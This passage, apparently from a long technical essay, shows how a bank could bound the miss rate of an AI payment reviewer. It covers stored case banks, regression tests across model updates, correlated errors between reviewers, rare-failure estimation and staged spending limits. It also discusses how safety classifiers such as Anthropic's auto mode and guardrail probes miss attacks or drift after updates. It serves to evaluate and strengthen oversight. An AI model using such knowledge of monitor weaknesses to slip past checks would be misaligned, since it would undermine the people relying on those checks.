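| Developers built the new system with better methods | A newer model from a generally improving series | This model may be an exception |
| Developers removed known defects | New instructions that deal with known misses | The fix may cause other misses |
| The new system adds a protection to the old one | A second reviewer that can also block orders | The addition may interfere with the original |
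| The old environment had more of the demands this system is known to fail on | A test with extra forgeries of the kinds this reviewer misses most | The bank may have misjudged which kinds those are |
| The old environment had more of the demands that such systems tend to fail on | A test with extra forgeries of the kinds that reviewers in general miss | This reviewer may have other weaknesses |
| The system has worked well for a long time in a harsher environment | A reviewer with a long record at banks that face more difficult fraud | The new bank's fraud may be harder in some unexpected way |

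The added protection is the strongest of these for a change of reviewer, because a second reviewer that can only block orders can't add misses, whatever the original's miss rate. The corresponding claim about a harsher test also holds for any miss rate, provided forgeries of each kind are as hard to catch in the test as in real traffic.

Knowing that a new system was built with better methods justifies much less reliance on the old system's record. Better methods make good systems more likely in general, but this new system may be unusually poor, or the old one may have been unusually good. The bank has this kind of evidence for most model updates.

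The claim that a new version of an AI reviewer fixes known defects is weak unless someone has tested that version for side effects, such as the wrong approvals that followed Simpson and colleagues' new instructions.

Different kinds of evidence lead to different mathematical statements, which can require very different numbers of new cases. Salako and colleagues call choosing the statement that gives the best result "an unethical and dangerous practice". The bank should therefore write down its reasons for expecting an improvement, and the statement that follows from them, before it calculates how many cases each statement would save.

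### When a longer old record weakens the claim

More clean cases for the old version can eventually reduce confidence in the new one. In one of Salako and colleagues' examples, a company has tested a self-driving car in one city and wants to use it in another. The company wants 95% confidence that the car has no more than one fatal event per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for American drivers. It is 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than that in each city, and 95% confident that the second city is no harder than the first.

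If the company ignored the first city, it would need 75.5 million miles in the second without a fatal event. A long clean record in the first city reduces this number and can make new miles unnecessary. But confidence in the claim about the second city peaks at about 460 million clean miles in the first, and each further clean mile there lowers it.

In the bank's case, suppose there is a 95% chance that both versions of the reviewer have a miss rate of 0.1%, and a 5% chance that the old one is perfect while the new one misses slightly more than 1%. A perfect reviewer always has a clean record, but one with a 0.1% miss rate catches 1,000 defective orders in a row only 37% of the time. If the old version has a clean record on 1,000 defective orders, the probability that the new one misses slightly more than 1% therefore rises from 5% to 13%. With a clean record on 5,000, it rises to 89%.

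None of the statements in Salako and colleagues' examples excludes such a prior, though they expect readers to object that experience rarely suggests an excellent old system makes a poor successor more likely. They advise an assessor who gets an absurd worst case to check for a mistake or for evidence that the statements left out. If neither explains the result, the prior may be a limiting case of plausible ones, and the assessor can't reject it merely because the result is unwelcome. For an AI reviewer, an excellent old version with a poor successor isn't entirely far-fetched. A developer may have tuned the old version's instructions for years to suit one model, and a new model may respond differently to them.

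### Where the number *c* can come from

Littlewood and colleagues knew of no one who had quantified their confidence that a new system was no worse than the old one. For bug fixes, they suggest 50% as a cautious value, because programmers improve a program more often than they make it worse. But at 50% confidence, the bank would need more cases than if it had no old record.

The bank could look at its own past updates instead. If it starts by assuming that every possible share of harmful updates is equally likely, then after eight harmless updates in a row, the probability that the next one is harmless is 9/10. To be 95% confident that at least 90% of updates are harmless, it would need 29 harmless updates in a row. Both calculations assume that the updates are alike and that the bank can recognize a harmful one. But an update that raised the miss rate from 0.1% to 0.3% would add only one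 miss per 500 defective orders, or one every five years in the bank's traffic.

The bank can get more direct evidence by running both versions on the same defective orders and comparing their verdicts. It can do this before the new version handles any payments, provided it has kept the orders.

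## Re-running stored cases on each new version

A new version of the bank's reviewer has no track record, but the bank can test it on every defective order in its files. This works less well with people, because a clerk who sees the same forgery twice may remember it. An AI reviewer that keeps no memory between orders judges a stored order as if it were new, unless the order was in its training data. At ten seconds an order, it can judge 299 orders in 50 minutes.

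A *case bank* is a stored set of defective cases that testers can re-run on later versions. Suppose it holds 299 independent orders that are representative of real fraud, and neither the developer nor the model has seen them. If a new version catches them all, the upper bound on its miss rate is 1%. This bound doesn't depend on the old version's results, so nobody has to argue that the update was harmless.

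### What to keep with each case

The payment order alone isn't enough to repeat the decision. The reviewer also saw the invoice and the supplier's history, and some of this changes later. Once the bank discovers a fraud, a clerk marks the supplier as fraudulent, and any version that looks the supplier up after that will block the order without having to detect anything. For each case, the bank should therefore save:

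- the order, its attachments and all other data the reviewer could look up, as they stood when the order arrived
- the old version's instructions, settings, verdict and reasons
- the kind of defect and how the bank confirmed it
- how the case came to light, whether through the reviewer, an audit, a complaint or a tester who planted it

Saving only what the old version looked up takes less storage, but a new version may look up something that wasn't saved. For example, when Anthropic gave auto mode more context, cases stored without that context could no longer test it fairly.

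*Alteron* (2026) describes a tool that runs a fixed test set on each version of a text classifier and stores the outputs. In 81 comparisons across four versions, it flagged 16 changes for the worse, 11 of them serious enough to block a release.

The case bank also needs sound orders, because an update can change how many orders a reviewer blocks. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity and flag harmful prompts. They set each classifier to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the language model without changing the classifier. In the worst of 18 tests, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although the classifier still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before. In one test the rate fell by at least half, which probably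 means more misses.

A payment reviewer that blocked 15% of sound orders would probably also catch more forgeries, so a test containing only forgeries would make it look like an improvement. The bank should therefore use stored sound orders to adjust the new version's cut-off before running the defective ones. In nine of their tests, Shire and Kim reset the cut-off using stored harmless prompts, and the false alarm rate returned to its target every time.

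### Comparing verdicts case by case

Suppose the bank runs both versions on the same 300 defective orders:

| | New version catches | New version misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version catches | 285 | 3 | 288 |
| Old version misses | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Total | 294 | 6 | 300 |

The miss rate has fallen from 4% to 2%, but the new version misses three orders that the old one caught. Comparing only the two rates would not reveal these *new misses*.

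McNemar's test (1947) checks whether such a difference could be chance. It uses only the 12 orders on which the versions disagree, because the 288 on which they agree don't help tell them apart. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one. A split at least as uneven as 9 to 3 would then occur about 15% of the time, so the improvement may not be real. When Anthropic compared auto mode with human testers on the same commands, the disagreements split 800 to 6, which is far too uneven to attribute to chance.

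The lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't show that the new version is as good as the old one. Suppose the new version missed five orders that the old one caught, and caught none that the old one missed. The difference would not be significant on the usual two-sided test, because five coin tosses all land the same way about 6% of the time, which is above the 5% cutoff. If the old version had caught 95 of the stored orders, the new one could miss about 5% of those and still pass.

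Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated how often this mistake lets a harmful update through. Their update made a model slightly worse than they allowed on one of 32 groups of cases, with 512 cases in each group. A rule that released the update unless a test detected harm let it through in 99.7% of trials, compared with 2.6% for a rule that required evidence of acceptable performance in every group. Having fewer cases makes the first rule easier to pass and the second harder. In a small test on real data, the stricter rule rejected every update because there were too few cases, including one update that raised average accuracy.

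The bank can apply the strict rule to each kind of defect separately without dividing the 5% risk among them. A version that is bad at catching employee fraud has to pass the employee fraud test, and it has at most a 5% chance of doing so, however many other tests there are. But each added test makes a good version more likely to fail. A version with a 0.1% miss rate on each of three kinds has a 74% chance of catching all 299 orders of one kind, but only a 41% chance of catching all 299 of each kind.

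### New misses behind a better average

Computer scientists have studied *negative flips*, answers that an update turns from right to wrong, since at least 2021. Recent measurements show that they are common even when a model improves overall. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. They compared each pair of models on three sets of questions, and the average score rose in six of the nine comparisons. In those six, the chance of a right answer fell by at least 20 percentage points on between 4.4% and 8.3% of questions.

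Xu and Wu chose question sets that these models sometimes got wrong, so the share would probably be lower on easier work. The share can also be much higher. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested five updates of small open models on six benchmarks. Average accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 combinations, yet between 2.6% and 55% of previously right answers became wrong. The 55% came from a Mistral update that raised the model's average score on mathematics problems by 1.8 points.

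Malware detectors are closer to the bank's reviewer, since a miss lets something harmful through. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, updated two types of detector on new samples every three months. After an update, malware that the detectors had caught before but now missed made up, on average, 3.2% and 6.1% of all the malware in the test. Retraining on all the old samples along with the new ones cut these figures to 1.2% and 2.4%.

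Ghiani and colleagues also tried penalizing a detector during training for changing correct verdicts. On a second set of malware, this cut new misses from 2.9% to 1.75%, but the share of malware caught also fell, from 85% to 81%. Developers can therefore reduce new misses while raising the overall miss rate, so the bank has to check both.

In Apollo Research's retest of auto mode on held-back attacks, the classifier repaired about half of its old misses and lost about 2% of its old catches. Anthropic doesn't give the number of attacks, so nobody outside can calculate bounds or run McNemar's test. But the two shares are enough to work out what the same trade would do to reviewers with different starting points:

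| Old miss rate | Old misses that remain | New misses | New miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 6% | 1.8% | 7.8% |
| 3.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 2.5% |

The trade is clearly worthwhile at a miss rate of 12%, the overall rate on the original and held-back attacks, though nearly a quarter of the remaining misses are new. At miss rates below about 3.8%, updating does harm, because a better reviewer has fewer misses for an update to repair and more catches for it to lose.

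The bank also can't save effort by re-running only the orders on which the old version had low confidence. Sheng and Lu found that the old model's low confidence predicted flips fairly well on multiple-choice questions, but little better than chance on some programming tasks.

### When one run is not enough

A reviewer may catch an order on one run and approve it on the next, so some apparent new misses are only random variation. In Xu and Wu's data, 202 results got reliably worse, but comparing a single run of each model showed a change from right to wrong in only 87 of them. It also showed 88 such changes in results that had not reliably worsened. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared single runs with sets of ten runs on an update of the model Llama. The single runs missed 179 of 425 reliable changes, and 83 of the 329 changes they showed were not reliable.

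The bank also needs to re-run the old version on the stored cases. If that version catches a certain type of forgery only half the time, the bank will have stored the ones it happened to catch, and the same version would miss about half of them on a second run. If the bank tested only the new version, it would blame the update for misses like these.

Running 299 orders ten times each takes a little over eight hours per version. The repeats show which orders' results have changed, but they don't tighten the bound on the miss rate, since repeats of the same order aren't independent cases. The tester should decide in advance which run of each order counts toward the bound.

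### Running both versions on live orders

The bank can also compare versions on current traffic, where it doesn't know in advance which orders are defective. Let *b* be the share of defective orders that the old version catches and the new one misses, *c* the share that only the new version catches, and *d* the share that both miss. Then

old miss rate = *c* + *d*

new miss rate = *b* + *d* = old miss rate + *b* − *c*

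Since *c* can't be negative,

new miss rate ≤ old miss rate + *b*

The bank therefore doesn't need to find the orders that both versions miss. It can proceed like this:

1. Both versions judge every order, but only the old version's verdict takes effect.
2. Clerks check each order that either version blocks.
3. Defective orders that only the old version blocked are new misses, and count towards *b*.
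4. Defective orders that only the new version blocked are old misses that it has repaired, and count towards *c*. The bank can still stop these payments.
5. Nobody checks the orders that both versions approve.

Engineers call re-running stored cases on a new version *shadow deployment*. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) includes it among its checks on software upgrades for robots. Screening before release caught 18 of 24 faulty upgrades and passed all 18 harmless ones, leaving six faulty upgrades for later checks to catch.

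Suppose each version blocks 2,000 orders a year, 1,800 of them blocked by both. The versions then disagree on 400 orders, and checking those is enough to show which version misses more. Clerks already check everything the old version blocks, so the comparison adds only 200 orders, or about 33 hours of work. Auditing enough of the approved orders to support a 1% claim about one year's orders would take 158,000 hours.

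Re-running stored cases saves labelling, however, but doesn't reduce the number of defective cases needed. If the old version catches 95 defective orders in the year and the new version misses none of them, the new version's miss rate among defective orders that the old version catches is at most 3.1%. So *b* is also at most 3.1%. If tests on planted orders had bounded the old version's miss rate at 1%, the new version's bound would be the sum of the two, 4.1%. Each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, so their sum holds with at least 90% confidence rather than 95%.

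Bringing the bound on *b* down to 1% would take 299 known catches, or more than three years of traffic. Even then the total would be 2%. With a bank of 299 representative stored orders that nobody has tuned to, it would be better to count the new version's misses on those orders directly.

If the bank stored last year's orders, it can run the new version on the 95 caught ones in 16 minutes instead of waiting a year for new catches. Running it on the 998,000 approved orders would take about 2,800 hours of computing, which can be split among many copies. Any defective orders it finds there were missed last year, which makes them especially valuable for the case bank.

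While the old model is still available, the bank can also let either version block an order, so the pair's miss rate can't exceed the old version's. This adds false alarms, and the bank has to pay to run two reviewers.

### How a case bank wears out

A stored case becomes less useful as a test each time developers learn something from it. Zhang and colleagues simulated a search through 100 harmful updates, all tested on the same data. Without a correction for the number of attempts, the search released a harmful update in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the permitted risk among the 100 candidates reduced this to 3.0%. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the old model if an update fails and testing any repaired version on new data, unless the tester planned for several attempts from the start.

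Such a plan can greatly reduce the number of cases needed. If the developer learns only whether a version passed, and both sides agree to stop at the first pass or after five failures, the bank can use one set of 459 orders for all five attempts, with no misses allowed. Using a fresh set for each attempt would take 2,295 orders. Each attempt has at most a 1% risk of passing a bad version, and a developer who hears only "failed" can't adapt the next version to particular orders. Once the developer sees the orders, the bank has to replace them.

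Ghiani and colleagues' results suggest that training on old cases prevents new misses, so the bank may want to give developers some of its stored orders. It should keep the rest sealed for certification. No order can serve both purposes, so the bank will need more defective orders in total.

Cases can also enter the training data by accident. Running a sealed order on a model that another company hosts sends the order to that company. A contract can forbid training on it, but the bank can hardly verify compliance. To detect this, testers can write fresh orders of the same kinds and compare the results. If a new version catches every stored order but misses several fresh ones, it may have learned the stored ones. Each check needs a new batch of planted orders.

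Even a perfectly sealed set goes out of date as attackers change their methods. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) follows a safety filter that the company Sangfor deployed at the end of March 2026. The team selected six new kinds of threat, including harmful requests rewritten in classical Chinese, from those that got past the filter between April and June. Six further versions of the filter followed. Whoever maintains the bank has to add new kinds of fraud as they are discovered and adjust the weight of each kind. They should also keep the old kinds, since an update can make the reviewer stop catching them.

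Defective orders that entered the case bank because an old version caught them are too easy on average, so they understate a new version's miss rate. Suppose 80 of every 100 defective orders are crude forgeries and 20 are skilled ones, and each version misses 1% of the crude ones and half of the skilled ones. Each version's true miss rate is then 10.8%. The old version catches about 79 crude forgeries and 10 skilled ones, which go into the case bank. The new version will miss only 6.5% of these stored orders if its misses are unrelated to the old version's within each group, and none of them if both versions miss exactly the same orders.

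To correct for this, the bank needs cases that the old version missed, from audits, complaints and testers who tried to get errors past it. These cases are the most expensive to collect, and their results should be reported separately from results for cases the old version caught.

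## What can be done when there are too few defective cases

With 29 independent defective orders, a bank can bound a reviewer's miss rate at 10%. If either of two such reviewers can block an order, the bank can multiply their bounds to bound the pair's miss rate at 1%, but only if the reviewers' misses are independent. Testing the 1% bound directly takes 299 orders.

### A second reviewer

The *joint miss rate* is the share of defective orders that both reviewers approve. If each reviewer has a miss rate of *m* and their misses have a correlation of ρ, then

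joint miss rate = *m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*)

For two reviewers that each miss 5%, this gives:

| Correlation | Joint miss rate | Escapes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.25% | 0.25 |
| 0.07 | 0.6% | 0.6 |
| 0.21 | 1.2% | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 2.6 |
| 1 (same misses) | 5% | 5 |

The pair meets the bank's 1% target only if the correlation is below about 0.16.

A 1986 paper by Knight and Leveson, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently, as software engineers had hoped. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program decided from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile, and had to pass 200 test cases before running on a million more.

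Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 expected if they failed independently. One program failed on 323 tests, and a program from the other university also failed on all of them. Independent programs with the same failure rates would have shared 0.3 failures on average.

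Some of the programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give wrong answers at limited precision. Knight and Leveson warn that their result may not extend to other programs. They add that running several programs may still help, though less than it would if the programs failed independently. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they accused some of the technique's advocates of describing the experiment inaccurately.

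Language models share errors too, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found substantially higher correlation among accurate models. Hossain and colleagues calculate that ten small judges with an average error correlation of 0.21 give only as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Using a model from another provider may not help much, because leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models.

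A weaker model can be a better partner for a leading model than a second leading model, because its errors overlap less with the first model's. If the error rates and correlations that Hossain and colleagues measured applied to misses, two of the best judges would both miss 4.8% of defective orders, while one of the best and a small one would both miss 3.6%. But the small judges were wrong about a third of the time, and a small model with that error rate on sound orders would block about 340,000 of them a year.

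A second reviewer that rarely catches anything helps little, even if its misses are only weakly correlated with the first reviewer's. The misses of auto mode and Anthropic's human testers had a correlation of about 0.09, yet adding the testers would have reduced auto mode's miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

### Testing the pair directly

If the bank can't assume independence, it has to test the pair as one system and count the defective orders that both approve. Bounding the joint miss rate at 1% takes 299 defective orders with no joint miss, the same as for a single reviewer. Bounding it at 0.25%, the rate that independence would imply, would take 1,197.

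The second reviewer makes the test easier to pass. A single reviewer with a 5% miss rate has almost no chance of catching 299 defective orders in a row, whereas a pair with a joint miss rate of 0.25% has a 47% chance.

The bank would also see which orders each reviewer missed alone, and might hope to use that information to shorten the test. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2002), in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Software-based Systems*, examined this for a plant with two protection channels, either of which can shut it down. With one convenient family of priors, the separate failures make no difference at all. With others they can help a little. In one example, the assessor already knows that one channel fails once in 1,000 demands and the other once in 2,000, and the pair then faces 10,000 demands without a joint failure:

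| Evidence used | 95% bound on the joint failure rate |
|---|---|
| Prior only | 0.0475% |
| No joint failures | 0.029% |
| No joint failures, but 10 and 5 separate ones | 0.018% |
| No failures of either channel | 0.0485% |

The last row is absurd, since a test with no failures has made the assessor less confident. This comes from treating the two channels' failure rates as exactly known. If the channels must fail that often and yet neither has failed separately, the calculated probability that they fail together rises.

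Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming that failures are independent, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to make it an axiom. A bank should add a second reviewer to reduce losses, but it shouldn't multiply the two reviewers' miss rates to get the combined rate it claims.

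### Making rare failures more frequent

*Importance sampling* is a way to measure a rare event by making it common and then correcting for the change. Suppose a model writes a certain faulty output once in 10,000 runs. A thousand runs would probably show no failure. If testers alter the model so that it fails once in ten runs, they will see about 100 failures, each of which the original model was 1,000 times less likely to produce. They count each as a thousandth of a failure, which gives 0.1 in 1,000 runs, or one in 10,000. In general, each failure *y* has a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one:

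failure rate = (1/*n*) × Σ *p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*), summed over the failures in *n* runs

The method fails if the altered model doesn't produce the same kinds of failure as the original. If half of the original model's failures are of a kind that the altered model almost never produces, the estimate will usually be half the true rate. When such a failure does appear, it gets a very large weight, which makes the estimate far too high.

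Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, published a related method in October 2026. They studied the open model Qwen3-8B after extra training ("fine-tuning") to write secure code. ALE has three steps:

1. *Amplify.* At each word, compare the probabilities that the model gives before and after the fine-tuning. Push the probabilities back in the opposite direction, past the original model, until insecure code becomes common.
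2. *Locate.* Generate outputs at several strengths of this push, without checking them for failures, and measure how far they have moved from the original model's. Use this to choose a strength just before the failure rate levels off.
3. *Estimate.* Generate 1,024 outputs at that strength and label each as a failure or not. The word probabilities in the failures show how steeply the failure rate changes with the push. Extend that slope in a straight line, on a logarithmic scale, back to the real model.

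In the main example, the 1,024 labelled runs contained 124 failures. Measuring the same rates directly took a few hundred thousand runs. ALE estimated 41 failure rates, some as low as a few in 100,000, and 37 of the estimates were within a factor of three of a direct count.

The large errors came with longer pieces of code, which can be insecure in several ways. These are five of the 12 cases, with each estimate divided by the directly counted rate, so that 1 is perfect:

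| Failure rate, direct count | Real failures also found in the amplified sample | ALE | Importance sampling on the same runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012% | 0% | 1.3 | 0.013 |
| 0.010% | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 0.008% | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 0.39% | 90% | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| 0.019% | 97% | 1.9 | 1.1 |

Where the amplified failures didn't cover the real ones, importance sampling gave estimates up to 77 times too low or 11 times too high. ALE was more accurate there, but one of its estimates was about eight times too low, with a 95% interval that didn't include the direct count. A tester can't detect this problem in advance, because measuring the coverage requires a collection of real failures.

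### What ALE would need for a reviewer

ALE measures how often a model fails on one fixed prompt. A reviewer's miss rate is the share of defective orders it approves across many different orders, and most of its misses probably come from orders it approves nearly every time. Suppose the bank has 299 stored forgeries and ALE shows that the reviewer approves each one only once in 10,000 runs. The bound on the miss rate for new forgeries is still 1%, because the next one may be of a kind that the reviewer always approves.

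The method is also a poor fit for the bank, which is short of forgeries. Reichherzer and colleagues reduce the number of labels needed, but the bank needs no labelling when it tests with known forgeries, since every approval is a miss.

To use ALE, the bank would have to draw the orders from a realistic mix of defects and check the results against direct counts on a reviewer whose misses are frequent enough to count. Reichherzer and colleagues' formulas allow for a mix of prompts, but the team tested only fixed prompts. ALE also requires two related versions of the model that differ in how often they approve forgeries, and access to the full word probabilities of both. A developer has that access, but a customer of a hosted model usually doesn't. If the reviewer answers "approve" or "block" without reasoning first, the developer can read the probability of "approve" for each order directly.

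ALE could still be useful for finding stored orders that the reviewer catches only narrowly. The bank could then write more forgeries like those.

### Starting with limited exposure

A bank with a short record can let the reviewer approve only what it can afford to lose. Suppose it tolerates an expected loss of €10,000 a year from misses. To be cautious, it assumes that the miss rate is at its upper bound and that all 100 defective orders are for the largest amount the reviewer may approve alone:

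| Clean defective orders so far | Upper bound | Largest order the reviewer may approve alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | €100 |
| 29 | 10% | €1,000 |
| 59 | 5% | €2,000 |
| 299 | 1% | €10,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | €100,000 |

Clerks confirm everything above the limit. This avoids a circular problem that *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes, in which only large-scale use can resolve the uncertainty about a system's safety, but that uncertainty is a reason to avoid large-scale use.

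Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) describe this practice mathematically in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*. They aim to limit the risk at each stage while safe operation provides evidence for moving to the next. Salako and Muhammad (2026) explain in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that the method combines a deployment plan with a worst-case probability of no failures over a limited future period. So the assessor doesn't have to show that the system is safe for its whole life before anyone uses it.

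A simplified calculation shows why exposure can grow quickly. Suppose that evidence from before use gives the bank 90% confidence that its reviewer practically never misses, and that the bank assumes nothing about the other 10%. After a clean record, the lowest possible chance of a clean next stage depends only on how long that stage is compared with the record:

| Defective orders in the next stage | Lowest chance of no miss |
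|---|---|
| One-tenth of the record so far | 99.6% |
| As many as the record so far | 97.4% |
| Three times the record so far | 95.1% |
| Ten times the record so far | 92.7% |

A bank that wants 95% confidence at each stage could begin with 25 defective orders while clerks confirm every approval, then allow 75 more, and then 300. In Strigini's (2023) graph of such a plan, the amount of operation that the evidence supports stays greater than the amount observed so far.

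Most of that speed comes from the initial 90% confidence. With a prior that treats all miss rates as equally likely, 299 clean cases would support 95% confidence of no misses in only the next 15 cases. It is also hard to believe that an AI reviewer practically never misses. If the bank is instead 90% confident that the miss rate is 0.1%, a stage of 300 defective orders has about a 26% chance of at least one miss even if that belief is right. Limiting the size of each payment therefore protects the bank better than a plan that depends on having no misses.

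A clean record on small payments may not apply to large ones, because fraudsters probably put more work into a €100,000 forgery than into a €500 one. The bank can have the reviewer judge the larger orders as well, while clerks still make the decisions. This builds a record on the next stage's orders before the reviewer decides any of them. If the clerks don't find the reviewer's misses, though, the record will look clean when it isn't.

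The bank should also log misses and false alarms separately. Salako and Muhammad found that records that count failures without giving their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to interpret them conservatively.

### When a new version interrupts the plan

At 100 defective orders a year, the stages of 25, 75 and 300 would take three months, nine months and three years. Few models last long enough to finish the third stage.

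*Certified Control* (2021) takes the strict view that a self-driving car's safe miles stop counting as statistical evidence once its code changes. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) works out a less strict alternative. In its example, a car has driven about 69 million miles without a fatality, and its developer wants 95% confidence that the next version has at most about one fatality per 92 million miles. If the developer is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, it needs no more miles. If the developer is 99% confident of this, it needs about 19 million more. At 80%, it needs so many more that an assessor may wonder why the old miles should count at all.

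A bank that has raised its reviewer's limit to €10,000 should therefore lower it again when the model changes. The size of the cut depends on how the new version performs on stored and fresh defective orders. If it catches 59 suitable defective orders without a miss, it can start at €2,000 rather than €100. Without such a rule, the bank would be giving the new version a limit based on the old version's record.

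### Taking the gravest cases away from the reviewer

Some limits should stay in place however long the record gets. The bank's directors want a miss rate of at most 0.1% for the ten largest defective orders a year. Showing this would take 300 years of traffic. Suppose 5,000 orders a year are large enough to threaten the bank, and clerks phone the supplier about each one. At ten minutes a call, the calls take about 830 hours a year. The claim about the AI reviewer then covers only the smaller orders, for which a 1% bound is enough.

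The same approach deals with kinds of defect that nobody has tested, such as payments that employees arrange for themselves. If the bank has a clerk review every payment to an employee's own account, the claim no longer has to cover most such payments.

But the bank would then have to show that the clerks catch forgeries, and it doesn't have 2,995 large forgeries to test them with either. Clerks who rarely see a forgery may also stop looking for one. A fixed rule is easier to check. For example, the payment software can refuse payments to any account outside an approved list, and engineers can verify this without knowing anything about the AI model. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) suggests the same division for cars. A subsystem that only brings the car to a safe stop can work without machine learning, so engineers can verify it by conventional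 methods and combine that evidence with road testing.

A rule protects only against what it describes. The approved list won't stop a forged invoice from an approved supplier, or a fraudster who persuades a clerk to add an account. Fraudsters can also split a large payment into ten small ones, so any limit should apply to a supplier's total over a week or a month as well as to single orders.

Anthropic has introduced "hard denies" in auto mode, which are categories of action that its classifier should never approve, even at the user's request, such as sending code or secrets to an outside party. This removes the classifier's most common mistake, treating an action as user-approved when it wasn't. However, the classifier can fail to identify an action as belonging to one of these categories, so hard denies also have a miss rate. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions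 themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Evidence other than testing

Kaur argues that if a failure is rare enough, developers should stop asking for larger tests and let other evidence carry the claim. The point at which this happens depends on the number of independent cases available, *N*, and on the factor *F* by which a clean result should shift the odds from an unacceptable miss rate to an acceptable one. If the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one, the lowest unacceptable rate that a test can deal with is about

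2 × ln(*F*)/*N*

With 1,000 defective orders, a bank can shift its odds tenfold only for miss rates above about 0.46%, and a hundredfold only for miss rates above 0.92%. A twofold shift requires a miss rate above 0.14%, so the bank can't shift its odds even twofold at the 0.1% limit for the largest orders.

Other evidence might include how the developer trained the reviewer, what information the reviewer sees, and what researchers find when they examine the model's internal workings. Strigini (2021) likewise concludes that assessors of self-driving cars must take into account everything they knew before the first drive, and that the assessment may be very hard even then.

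Hardly anyone knows how often such evidence is wrong. Kaur calculates a limit on the strength of evidence from a clean test, but not from studies of a model's internals or from expert judgment, and leaves open how to combine different kinds of evidence. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) point out that people can rarely be certain of a claim about reliability. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly an assessment made before operation can fail.

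Even a small chance that a safety argument is wrong can account for most of the estimated risk. Strigini (2025) gives the example of a safety analysis that puts the chance of an accident at one in ten million per mission. If there is a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong and the true figure is one in 100, the overall chance is about one in 1,000. It would be almost the same if the analysis had put the chance at one in 100 million.

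Strigini suggests two remedies. One is a backup claim, a weaker limit that would hold even if the main argument failed. The other is safe operation under close monitoring. Suppose a developer's argument puts the bank's reviewer at a miss rate of 0.01%, and the bank has a 10% doubt about it:

| Miss rate if the argument is wrong | Expected miss rate before testing | After 100 clean defective orders |
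|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.51% | 0.013% |
| 1% (with a backup claim) | 0.11% | 0.049% |

A hundred orders are far too few to demonstrate a rate of 0.01%, but they are enough to detect an argument that is badly wrong. They are much less useful for detecting one that is only moderately wrong, so the second row improves less. Combining testing with other evidence therefore works better than using either alone, provided the 10% is realistic.

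To find out how often such arguments are right, the bank would have to collect similar ones about earlier reviewers and check them. It would need 29 arguments, all correct, to show with 95% confidence that they fail at most one time in ten, and 299, all correct, to show that they fail at most one time in 100. Checking each argument would require enough defective cases to confirm that the reviewer was as good as its developer had argued.
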